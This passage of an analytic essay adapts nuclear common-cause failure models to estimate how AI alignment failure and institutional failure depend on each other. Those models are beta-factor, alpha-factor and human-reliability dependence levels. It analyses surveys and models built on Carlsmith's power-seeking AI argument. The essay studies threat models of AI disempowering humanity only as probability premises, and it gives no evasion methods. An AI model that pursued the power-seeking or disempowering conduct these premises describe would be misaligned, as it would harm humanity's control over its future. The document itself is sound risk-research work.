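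The reactor industry has therefore long worried about common causes both because its equipment rarely fails and because the dependence is strong. Common causes dominate the failure of reactor safety systems, but that doesn't imply that they dominate P(T and G).

### What one number leaves out

Critics soon questioned whether beta was a stable quantity. Fleming and Raabe had argued that it varied so little between types of component that it might be more fundamental than the rate of shared failures itself. George Apostolakis, a specialist in reactor risk, called this unacceptable. He added that the model assumes failures arrive at a steady rate, which does not fit equipment that fails only when someone tries to use it. Edwards and Watson objected that dividing shared failures by all failures is useful only if shared and independent failures resemble each other, which nobody had shown. If better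 bearings halved a pump's independent failures but did not affect failures from floods, beta would almost double even though the danger from floods was the same.

Human error posed a further problem. Fleming's group claimed that the model treats operator errors accurately, because an operator who mishandles one pump would probably mishandle its twin. Samanta and Mitra disagreed, because operators work on pumps in sequence. An operator who mis-sets the valve on the first of three pumps may well repeat the mistake on the other two, but one who first errs on the second pump seldom goes back and mis-sets the first. The number of failures therefore depends on where the mistake began, whereas a hardware fault in any one pump could spread to the others.

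The most practical complaint was that the model assumes a shared cause disables every component, so it cannot describe a cause that disables two pumps out of four. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found twenty versions of the model, many of them attempts to deal with this. They report that the original works well for pairs but makes larger groups look less reliable than they have been in practice.

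The multiple Greek letter model, introduced in 1983, adds more fractions. Beta is the chance that a cause that disables one component also disables at least one other. Gamma is the chance that a cause that disables two also disables a third, and delta is the chance that a cause that disables three also disables a fourth. With three pumps, q = 0.001, a beta of 0.1 and an invented gamma of 0.5, a shared cause disables all three with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005, half the figure from the beta-factor model.

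The alpha factor model counts events instead of components. An event is one occasion on which one or more components fail for the same reason, and alpha-k is the fraction of events that disable exactly k components. Suppose the records for paired pumps contain 100 events, of which 98 disabled one pump and 2 disabled both, so alpha-2 is 0.02. Those events involved 102 pump failures, 4 of them from shared causes, so beta is about 0.04 if the plants test both pumps together. Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, prefer alpha factors because they have a firmer basis in sampling and let analysts state defensible uncertainty ranges. Most American plant models now use either alpha factors or the multiple Greek letter model.

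The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reviews two exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, in which teams applied different models to the same problem. According to the review, both exercises showed that the choice of model is unimportant if the teams use consistent data.

### Collecting and coding the failures

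American plants report significant events to the NRC, and for many years they also reported failures of individual components to an industry database. Marshall and colleagues describe how analysts searched both sets of reports for the years 1980 to 1995. A group of failures counted as a common-cause event if it met four criteria:

- At least two components failed or were degraded, including faults found in testing that would have stopped them from working.
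- The failures were close enough in time to put the component group's safety task in doubt.
- A single cause and a coupling mechanism produced them.
- The failures lay within the components' agreed boundaries, so that a pump did not count as failed because its power supply had.

A cause explains why one component failed, and a coupling mechanism, or coupling factor, explains why the same cause affected another. For example, poor lubrication may be the cause of two pump failures, and the coupling factor may be the crew that maintains both pumps.

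Two analysts read each report, a specialist in reactor risk checked the results for consistency, and then an outside expert reviewed them. Marshall and colleagues still list the analysts' interpretation of brief written reports as a source of uncertainty, along with variability in the data and differences between plants. They advise users to look at the individual events before relying on an average.

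Typical values are now lower than Fleming's. A recent all-purpose estimate of alpha-2 for a pair of components is 0.0205, meaning that about one failure event in fifty disables both. That implies a beta of about 0.04, or about 0.02 if plants test the two components at staggered times. With a beta of 0.04, the running example gives 0.304.

The average hides large differences between components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the starting values that analysts use before adding a particular component's records. The values for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent below the all-purpose values, and those for valves are 20 to 100 per cent above. Strainers, which catch debris in water, have values two to three times higher, which makes sense because debris in a shared water supply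 reaches every strainer.

Ma and colleagues, who work mainly at Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, also show that the records are getting thinner:

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete failures of the whole group, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 2 |

This is good news for safety, but it makes the estimates harder to update. The laboratory revises its figures every five years from the latest fifteen years of data, and Ma and colleagues think it may soon need a new method.

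### Different betas for different causes

The alpha factor model doesn't distinguish between the reasons components fail together. This matters when the NRC judges how serious a lapse at a plant was. If one generator fails because of poor maintenance, for example, the NRC raises the estimated chance that the other generators would have failed too, using a number averaged over every kind of cause, including design faults and storms. Plant owners complained that the average includes causes that had nothing to do with the event.

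*Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) compares two replacements. One splits the alpha factor by cause, and the other is a more elaborate model that follows causes through the factors linking components. The study recommends the first. For each cause, the causal alpha factor is the fraction of events from that cause that disabled k components. The average of these fractions, weighted by how often each cause occurs, is the ordinary alpha factor.

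For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an ordinary alpha-2 of 0.0107. It is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. All three exceed the ordinary value because the remaining failures, which start inside the component or have other or unknown causes, are much less likely to be shared. For some types of equipment, the environmental value is up to sixteen times the ordinary one.

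At the same conference in July 2026, three engineers from the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse doubted that the database can support the method (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026, *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*). The database allows only one cause per event, but real failures have several. They cite a pump that failed because humidity from a steam leak reached its controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff had not sealed properly. The event could count as environmental or human, and the choice changes both estimates.

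The coding is also inconsistent. For one event, the cause is listed as a manufacturing error in the group's record but as wear in the record for one of its components. Of the events with unknown causes, about 438 are independent failures and only 2 are common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts look harder for a cause when several components fail together.

Splitting sparse records five ways also makes the estimates very uncertain. Reactor analysts describe uncertainty with an error factor, usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5 per cent have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20. If a model needs one of the dropped estimates, they would obtain it another way, such as by asking experts.

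The laboratory largely agrees with the industry about the data, although the industry has an interest in lower estimates of shared failure. For now, Ma and colleagues recommend estimates by component type over cause-specific ones, because matching causes to events and pooling dissimilar equipment add too much uncertainty.

The environmental figures are the most relevant to T and G. For extreme environmental stress, Wishart and colleagues report an alpha-2 of 0.219, about ten times the average. They argue that such events should not be in the parametric model. A storm that clogs a plant's water intake has its own probability and consequences, so analysts should represent it explicitly. A war or an intense race between AI developers is more like that storm than like a worn bearing, which is a reason to give it its own node instead of including it in an average.

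### Five levels for human error

Reactor risk models have no variable for bad maintenance management, although it can affect every pump in a plant. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), current models capture some of the effect of such organisational factors mainly through their estimates of shared failure. The other way is human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes.

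The standard scale of dependence comes from the human reliability handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed for the NRC in 1983. Each of its five levels gives the probability that someone fails at a task after failing at the one before. N is the probability that they fail at the task when their earlier performance is irrelevant. The table applies the scale to the running example, with T as the first failure, G as the second and N = 0.6. The last column shows a rare error with N = 0.001.

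| Dependence | Chance of the second failure, given the first | P(G given T) | P(T and G) | With N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

Each formula moves the probability a fixed fraction of the way from N to 1, which is a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. Even low dependence raises the chance of a second error to at least 5 per cent, however rare that error normally is.

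An analyst chooses the level by asking whether the same people do both tasks, how close the tasks are in time and place, how similar the tasks are, and how much stress the people are under. The fractions are the handbook's conventions, not measured frequencies. They are easy to use because the analyst picks one of five words instead of estimating a probability.

In the running example, a beta of 0.1 corresponds almost exactly to low dependence, 0.25 to moderate and 0.67 to high. These labels provide a rough check on the assessor who believes that P(G given T) is 0.8, because that belief is high dependence on this scale.

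The human scale fits T and G better than beta does because it allows two different tasks with different probabilities. It also takes their order into account, which matters when governments have to respond to systems that developers have already built. And it describes people and organisations. But it was designed for an operator working through a checklist over minutes or hours, not for institutions that have years to learn from a technical failure. It also has no level for negative dependence, so it can't represent a first failure that makes people more careful the next time.

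The levels are also too coarse for T and G. Zero, low and moderate dependence give joint probabilities between 0.30 and 0.33, and the next level gives 0.40. Most of the plausible disagreement about P(G given T) lies between moderate and complete dependence, where the scale has only one intermediate level.

### Carrying the method over to AI

Beta describes similar components, such as two pumps of the same design in the same building, whereas T is a failure of research and G is a failure of institutions. The IAEA treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, so following its rule literally would set beta for T and G at zero. But the rule is a convention for deciding where to spend effort, not a finding that diverse components fail independently. The IAEA itself warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. It also mentions the Surry plant in Virginia,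 whose backup feedwater system had two pumps driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine. Analysts found that steam could get into all three and stop them from pumping, so they added that mechanism to the plant model explicitly.

The IAEA recommends modelling a dependency explicitly wherever analysts can identify its mechanism. Parametric models such as the beta-factor model are meant for the dependencies that remain. An assessor who has included competition or short timelines as a node should therefore use a beta, if at all, only for causes not represented by a node, to avoid counting the same cause twice.

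There is also no database of AI cases to match the reactor records. Reactor values are a poor substitute, because they differ several-fold between strainers and pumps within the same industry. Ma and colleagues report doubts even about applying figures from one reactor to equipment shared with the reactor next door, where the links are probably weaker. The familiar beta of 0.1 would therefore have no empirical support if applied to T and G.

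Beta for pumps is a frequency, and more records can improve the estimate. T and G will each turn out true or false only once, so their beta can only express a belief about how much of the risk comes from causes that would defeat both. The beta-factor model also can't produce negative dependence, so it can't represent a technical failure that alarms governments into acting.

Several habits of reactor analysts are still useful without the data, and the most useful is the search for coupling factors. An assessor who knows that a race makes both failures more likely has identified a cause, but also has to explain how it affects each side. The race might affect safety teams through release dates, and governments through fear of falling behind another country. If regulators rely on tests that developers design and run, a flaw in those tests affects both sides, even without a race. If both sides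 recruit from the same few specialists, they may overlook the same dangers. Each link suggests its own remedy, such as independent tests or staff trained elsewhere, and asking whether that remedy exists is one way to judge how strong the link is.

Some versions of the beta-factor model use a checklist to set beta. Of the twenty models that Govardhan Rao and colleagues found, nine set beta without any event data. Experts instead score a system's defences, such as how well designers have separated its components, how similar and complex these are, and how good the procedures and training are. Better defences mean a lower beta. One could write such a checklist for AI, with questions about separate funding, testing and staff. The scores would show which arrangements share the most, but converting them into a beta would still be guesswork, because AI assessors have no equivalent of the plant failure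 records that engineers can compare their scores with.

The IAEA suggests screening groups of similar components by giving each group a beta of 0.1, which it presumes to be on the high side, solving the whole model, and then studying in detail only the groups that matter to the result. An assessor could screen an AI risk model with many premises in a similar way, by applying moderate dependence to each pair in turn and recording how much the total changes. If the premises have probabilities near one half, moderate dependence will change the total much for only a few pairs, and the assessor can leave the other pairs alone. High dependence is worth a separate run, because the running example rises by only 0.03 under moderate dependence but by 0.10 under high.

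After a generator fails, plant owners often cite successful tests of the other generators as evidence that the fault was isolated. The NRC doesn't accept this, because poor maintenance can be a shared cause and still leave some equipment working on the day of the test. Similarly, a regulator's success in handling one AI incident does not show that it would cope in the circumstances that made the technical failure possible.

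## What surveys and forecasts reveal about linked premises

Nobody can count AI catastrophes the way reactor analysts count pump failures, so the nearest substitute is the probabilities people give when researchers ask for them. Several groups have answered questions about both the technical and the institutional side. In their answers, thinking that alignment is hard is only weakly associated with expecting institutions to fail. Even a strong association between these beliefs would not show that the failures themselves tend to occur together.

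### Carlsmith's reviewers

Carlsmith asked twelve reviewers of his 2021 report, among them philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, for their own probabilities on his six premises. As in the report, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. The table gives eleven reviewers' answers in per cent, ordered from the lowest total to the highest, alongside Carlsmith's own.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
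|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
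| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to use the six steps. He gave 85 per cent for timelines, 95 per cent for something like alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95 per cent for catastrophe given both. The product is about 77 per cent, more than three million times Thorstad's total.

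Soares objected to the argument's structure as well as its numbers. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so the argument with many premises should be the one for survival. He also expects civilisation to respond so badly that we would fail even if alignment were not very hard. On this view, dependence between T and G can change their joint probability only slightly. If each has a probability of 0.95, the Fréchet bounds put the joint probability between 0.90 and 0.95.

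Some of the reviewers' written comments are more informative about the link than their numbers. The first anonymous reviewer thinks alignment is probably hard but gives only 10 per cent to high-impact failures, because they are optimistic that warning shots and feedback will prompt corrections. Kokotajlo sees many ways that suitable warnings could fail to arrive. Nanda wanted warning shots treated as a separate variable, which would make them a node like the accident W. These are claims about how one failure would affect the other, and they support different conclusions.

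### Correlating the answers

An analyst on an online forum tested whether the reviewers' answers on the six premises were correlated. The analyst first converted each probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If each sign were an independent fair coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

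The analyst warned readers to put almost no trust in this figure. All 15 coefficients come from the same handful of people, so they aren't independent, and one unusual reviewer can push many of them in the same direction. The analyst also left out the second anonymous reviewer and had to invent most of Soares's entries, splitting one of his 95% estimates evenly over two premises and the other over three. This made Soares's estimates among the highest on five premises at once, which would itself tend to make the coefficients positive. The analyst also wondered whether the post would have included the test if it had come out the other way.

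Most of the 15 pairs also have nothing to do with T and G. The relevant ones connect alignment difficulty with the two premises that stand in for institutional failure. Ten reviewers gave a separate number for all three, and these are the correlations between their log-odds:

| Alignment difficulty and | All ten | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact failures | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Disempowerment | 0.91 | 0.68 |
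| Both of these, multiplied together | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The last row best matches T and G, but most of its correlation comes from one philosopher who thinks the whole argument is very improbable. With nine people, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.27. People who find alignment hard may really tend to expect disempowerment, but nine or ten opinions are too few to establish how strong that tendency is.

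### Correlated answers and dependent events

Even a strong correlation in a large sample between respondents' probabilities for the technical premise (T) and the governance premise (G) would show how answers vary across respondents, not whether any respondent thinks the premises are linked. Suppose two people are each certain that T and G are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.8. Their answers are perfectly correlated, though neither person believes in any link. If instead every respondent gives T 0.5, G 0.6 and P(G given T) 0.8, there is no variation to correlate, yet they all believe in strong dependence.

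Temperament or worldview could explain the first case. A gloomy person may give high probabilities to bad outcomes of every kind. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many fields will think that alignment is hard, because safety methods stop working after a jump, and that a takeover could happen too fast for anyone to correct. People who read the same authors will also tend to agree on several premises at once.

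The test for dependence is whether the same person gives G a higher probability if T is true than if T is false. Carlsmith's survey doesn't allow this comparison because every reviewer estimated institutional failure only on the assumption that alignment is difficult.

### When the pattern across people matters

Correlation across people matters when someone combines their opinions. Someone who weights the two respondents above equally is in the same position as the single assessor who was unsure between two views, and gets a joint probability of 0.34 instead of 0.30.

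This dependence is real for whoever pools the responses, because learning that T is true would be a reason to give more weight to the respondent who expected it.

The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show the same effect. Ten of them gave a number for each of the first five premises, up to the disempowerment of humanity. Multiplying each reviewer's five numbers and then averaging the products gives 10.9 per cent. Averaging the ten numbers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 6.6 per cent. A simulation that draws the number for each premise from a randomly chosen reviewer also averages 6.6 per cent, because it can combine Kokotajlo's timelines with Thorstad's view of alignment. Anyone who builds a model from survey answers, as Froolow did with 42 respondents, has to choose whether to multiply or average first.

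For alignment difficulty and the institutional stand-in alone, the figures are 22 and 18 per cent. In both cases the higher figure comes from keeping each person's answers together. That seems the better choice, since each combination of answers is one that somebody actually believes. But Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 70 per cent of the 10.9, so the result depends heavily on who happened to be a reviewer.

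### Whether long chains understate the risk

Soares, Kokotajlo and the forum analyst all worry that multiplying many probabilities together tends to produce estimates that are too low, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. One of the critics' two complaints is that a product covers only one route to catastrophe, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The analyst thinks people exaggerate this problem, because a catastrophe would usually imply most of the premises. Carlsmith similarly thinks that no more than about half of the risk comes from the scenarios he can identify in which a premise is false.

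The other complaint is that people don't condition enough, which the analyst considers the real fallacy. Suppose an assessor gives an 80 per cent chance that the world is forgiving, in which case each of three premises has a probability of 0.2, and a 20 per cent chance that it is harsh, in which case each has a probability of 0.9. The premises are independent within either kind of world.

| Premises already true | Chance that the world is harsh | Probability of the next premise |
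|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 34% |
| One | 53% | 57% |
| Two | 84% | 78% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 15 per cent. An assessor who judges each premise separately answers 34 per cent all three times and gets 3.9 per cent. This mistake is easy to make, because someone who holds the forgiving view has to answer the third question as if that view had already proved wrong twice.

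The analyst compares this to a trader who bets against the market on three stocks and loses each time. The trader would hesitate before a fourth bet, even with a new and apparently unrelated reason for it, because the losses show that market prices reflect information the trader lacks. In the same way, a sceptic who has conceded that alignment is hard should give more weight to the views of those who predicted this, including their views on institutions. Doing this while still thinking in one's own terms is difficult.

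In reply, Carlsmith agrees that long chains raise these questions but thinks that refusing to break up a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. Experienced forecasters often break questions into steps for this reason. One of them, replying to critics of the report, wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that looking at each step usually lowers the estimate. Listing several routes to disaster, none of them too improbable, can mislead in the other direction by making the total feel large.

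The estimate also depends on whether one multiplies the premises for catastrophe or those for survival. If catastrophe needs six things, each with probability 0.8, treating them as independent gives a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. If survival needs six such things, the same assumption gives a 74 per cent chance of catastrophe. Insufficient conditioning lowers the estimate of whichever outcome has the long chain, so someone who adopts Soares's framing and conditions too little will overstate the risk. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland makes the related complaint that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias everyone towards low estimates.

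Neither side has shown how large the bias is in practice. The analyst has often seen people claim that multiplying many probabilities has produced estimates that are too low, but has not seen good evidence for it. Of the ten reviewers who answered the first five premises, only Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate far from the product of his own answers, 65 per cent compared with 44 per cent. He may have been including other routes to catastrophe or correcting for the fallacy, which he had raised as a concern.

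### Superforecasters on the same premises

Superforecasters have an outstanding record on questions that resolve within a year or so. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited a group of them to review Carlsmith's argument, and he presents the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The figures are medians.

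| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

As a group, the superforecasters find alignment harder than Carlsmith does but trust society's response far more, a combination that a single scale from optimist to pessimist can't produce. Multiplying the high-impact and disempowerment rows gives 1.25 per cent for them and 26 per cent for him. Their view is closer to that of the first anonymous reviewer, who thinks a hard technical problem is likely but a failure to correct it is unlikely.

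Multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent that the superforecasters gave for all six premises together. This gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of individual products. For the ten Carlsmith reviewers who answered the first five premises, the product of the medians is higher, at 11 per cent, than the median of their individual products, at 3.8 per cent. Only comparing each person's product with their own overall estimate could reveal the fallacy.

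Good Judgment asked survey respondents whether multiplying the premise probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the whole outcome directly and, if so, in which direction. Carlsmith gives the wording of the question but not the answers. Even if the two estimates consistently differed, that would not show which was wrong, since there is no more reason to trust a direct estimate than a product.

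### Forecasts conditional on other events

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute come closer to asking about links in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the probability of a final outcome. Here the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000.

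The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then estimated the probability of some of these events, and the probability of extinction if each one happened. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25 per cent and the experts put it at 16.8 per cent. Four of the events relate to T and G. The multiplier is the probability of extinction given the event, divided by the respondent's original estimate.

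| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |
| Failing institutions by 2050 | 31% | 1.0 | 43% | 0.9 |
| By 2070, heavy AI investment, experts who find alignment very hard, and too little political attention to safety | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
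| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 6% | 23 | not asked | not asked |

The experts estimate that neither a missing technical solution nor failing institutions would change the risk much alone, but that a hard technical problem combined with political neglect would quadruple it. One would expect this if catastrophe needs both failures.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these ratings. Only four to six experts answered each question, and different experts answered different ones. The combined event also includes heavy investment, which could raise the risk by itself. "Failing institutions" refers to collapsing charitable donations, soaring corruption or spreading autocracy, which is very different from failing to stop a dangerous AI system. "No aligned AGI" is also true if nobody builds AGI, which is probably why the superforecasters became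 less worried on hearing it. McCaslin and colleagues advise against placing much weight on the ratings.

These multipliers link each event to extinction, whereas the link between T and G is between two of the events. One further exercise covered links of that kind: seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four events, and to extinction in each combination. One pair of events was experts judging that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible, and AI killing over a million people without an adequate response. The average joint probability for this pair was 2.82 per cent. In the earlier surveys, the average probabilities of the two events were 39 and 6 per cent, which would give about 2.3 per cent if the events were independent.

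The difference could reflect some positive dependence, but it could also come from rounding, respondents changing their minds between surveys, or averaging the answers of people who disagree. Another of the four events was a power-seeking system that its developers have to shut down. A joint probability for that event and the ineffectual response would be the closest thing to a forecast of the link between T and G, although the ineffectual response event requires a million deaths as well as an institutional failure.

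Two of the seven superforecasters also raised their estimates of extinction between the main survey and this one, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause could be either working through the combinations or events in the intervening months. If the exercise was the cause, that would support the charge that people condition too little until something forces them to.

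### A study of the disagreement itself

The same institute ran an eight-week collaboration in April and May 2023 between eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

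Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the median was 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned). They disagreed about how long AI would take to surpass humans by a wide margin, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond. So the concerned group was more pessimistic about both the technical and the institutional questions.

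This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recruitment partly produced it. The organisers chose people who disagreed about the total probability of catastrophe. Someone whose total is 20 per cent has to give fairly high probabilities to every necessary premise, while a group with tiny totals will on average give lower probabilities to each. Selecting people this way makes their answers to different premises correlate even if those answers are unrelated in the wider population. Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in worldview beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

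Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In their view, a leap in capability had produced a political reaction that made catastrophe less likely. This is only three people, but they described a connection between events, which a correlation across respondents cannot show.

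None of these studies measures the link between T and G directly. They also date from 2021 to 2024, before the incidents and training pauses of 2026 gave people more concrete evidence for judging institutions. To measure the link directly, researchers could ask each respondent how likely developers are to make AI systems safe in time, how likely institutions are to fail if developers succeed, and how likely institutions are to fail if developers don't. Before pooling the answers, researchers could then calculate the four-cell table for each respondent and see whether most respondents believe the dependence is positive.

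## AI risk models that were built, and how far dependence moved their answers

Three models from 2022 and 2023, all drawing on Carlsmith's argument, attach a number to every premise, so a reader can recalculate their answers under different assumptions about dependence.

| Model | What people supplied | How the model joins the premises | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froolow's simulation (2022) | Six probabilities from each of 42 people | Multiplies one randomly chosen answer per premise | 1.6% |
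| Analytica version of Carlsmith (2023) | Six probabilities from each of his reviewers, or from the user | Multiplies, with an optional spread around each number | 9.15% |
| Bayesian network (2022) | 5 starting probabilities and about 25 conditional ones | Follows arrows between 11 variables | 1.68% |

The results measure slightly different things. Froolow estimates the risk once someone has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), whenever that happens, while the other two estimate the risk up to 2070 and allow for the chance that nobody builds such a system.

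### Froolow's simulation

Froolow, a pseudonymous health economist, published *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in 2022 as an entry to a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation. The fund's central estimate of the risk was 15 per cent. Froolow surveyed online communities that discuss AI risk and received 42 responses, 14 of them from self-described full or marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but replaced the one about timelines with one about whether somebody deliberately directs the AI to do something catastrophic. Respondents answered each question on the assumption that the earlier premises were true.

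| Premise, once AGI exists | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
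| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Same outcome, asked about directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow computed each average by converting the answers to odds, taking their geometric mean and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives extreme answers more influence than a simple mean does. For answers of 50, 99 and 99.99 per cent, the simple mean is 83 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 99 per cent.

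Froolow then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study whether there are other civilisations in the galaxy. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six premises and multiplies the answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent were 50 per cent or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6 per cent, which he used as his headline figure.

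One low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds 1. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and a sixth answer of 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. Froolow concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

Much of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent comes from the choice of average. The simple mean of the simulated products was about 9.6 per cent. When a simulation draws each premise separately, the mean of the products equals the product of the simple means, apart from sampling error. The simple means of the six premises must therefore multiply to about 9.6 per cent, so switching to them accounts for the fall from 18.7 to about 9.6 per cent. The rest comes from summarising 5,000 very unequal products with a geometric mean of odds.

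A commenter's example shows why the choice of average matters for decisions. You win a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2 or 98 per cent of the time, with even odds. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 per cent. The simple mean, 25 per cent, is the correct overall chance, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9 per cent. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is a good bet at 25 per cent and a bad one at 9. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should likewise use the simple mean of the risk estimates, which is 9.6 per cent.

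Froolow has only a weak preference for the geometric mean and considers the spread more important than any average. He recommends research to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which is good advice if the spread corresponds to something researchers could discover. But the commenter who gave the coin example also pointed out that the same 10 per cent risk can have many spreads, such as an even chance of 1 or 19 per cent, or a 10 per cent chance of 99.1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of 0.1 per cent. Which description is useful depends on what people can learn or change. Froolow's spread describes combinations of survey answers, and most of them mix several people's views.

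### Whether the survey answers were correlated

In the essay, Froolow calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gives the example of developers reaching AGI by simulating human brains, which would affect both when AGI arrives and how hard alignment is. After some early experiments, he was convinced the problem was not fatal, but he thought fixing it would take a better statistician than him.

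A critic imagined two equally credible experts. One gives each of the six premises a probability of 10 per cent, for a total risk of one in a million, and the other gives each 99 per cent, for a total of 94 per cent. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should estimate the risk at 47 per cent. Drawing each premise's probability separately from the two experts gives an average risk of only 2.6 per cent (0.545 to the sixth power), because most draws mix their views in ways that neither would accept.

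Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method as applied to AI risk, and offered three defences. First, he knew of no work that made a strong theoretical case for correlation between particular premises. Second, he posted a table of the correlations between the 42 respondents' answers. More were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level than chance would produce, but most of these involved the alignment premise. Third, he had already tested a shorter model that merged closely linked premises, and it still put a lot of probability on low-risk worlds.

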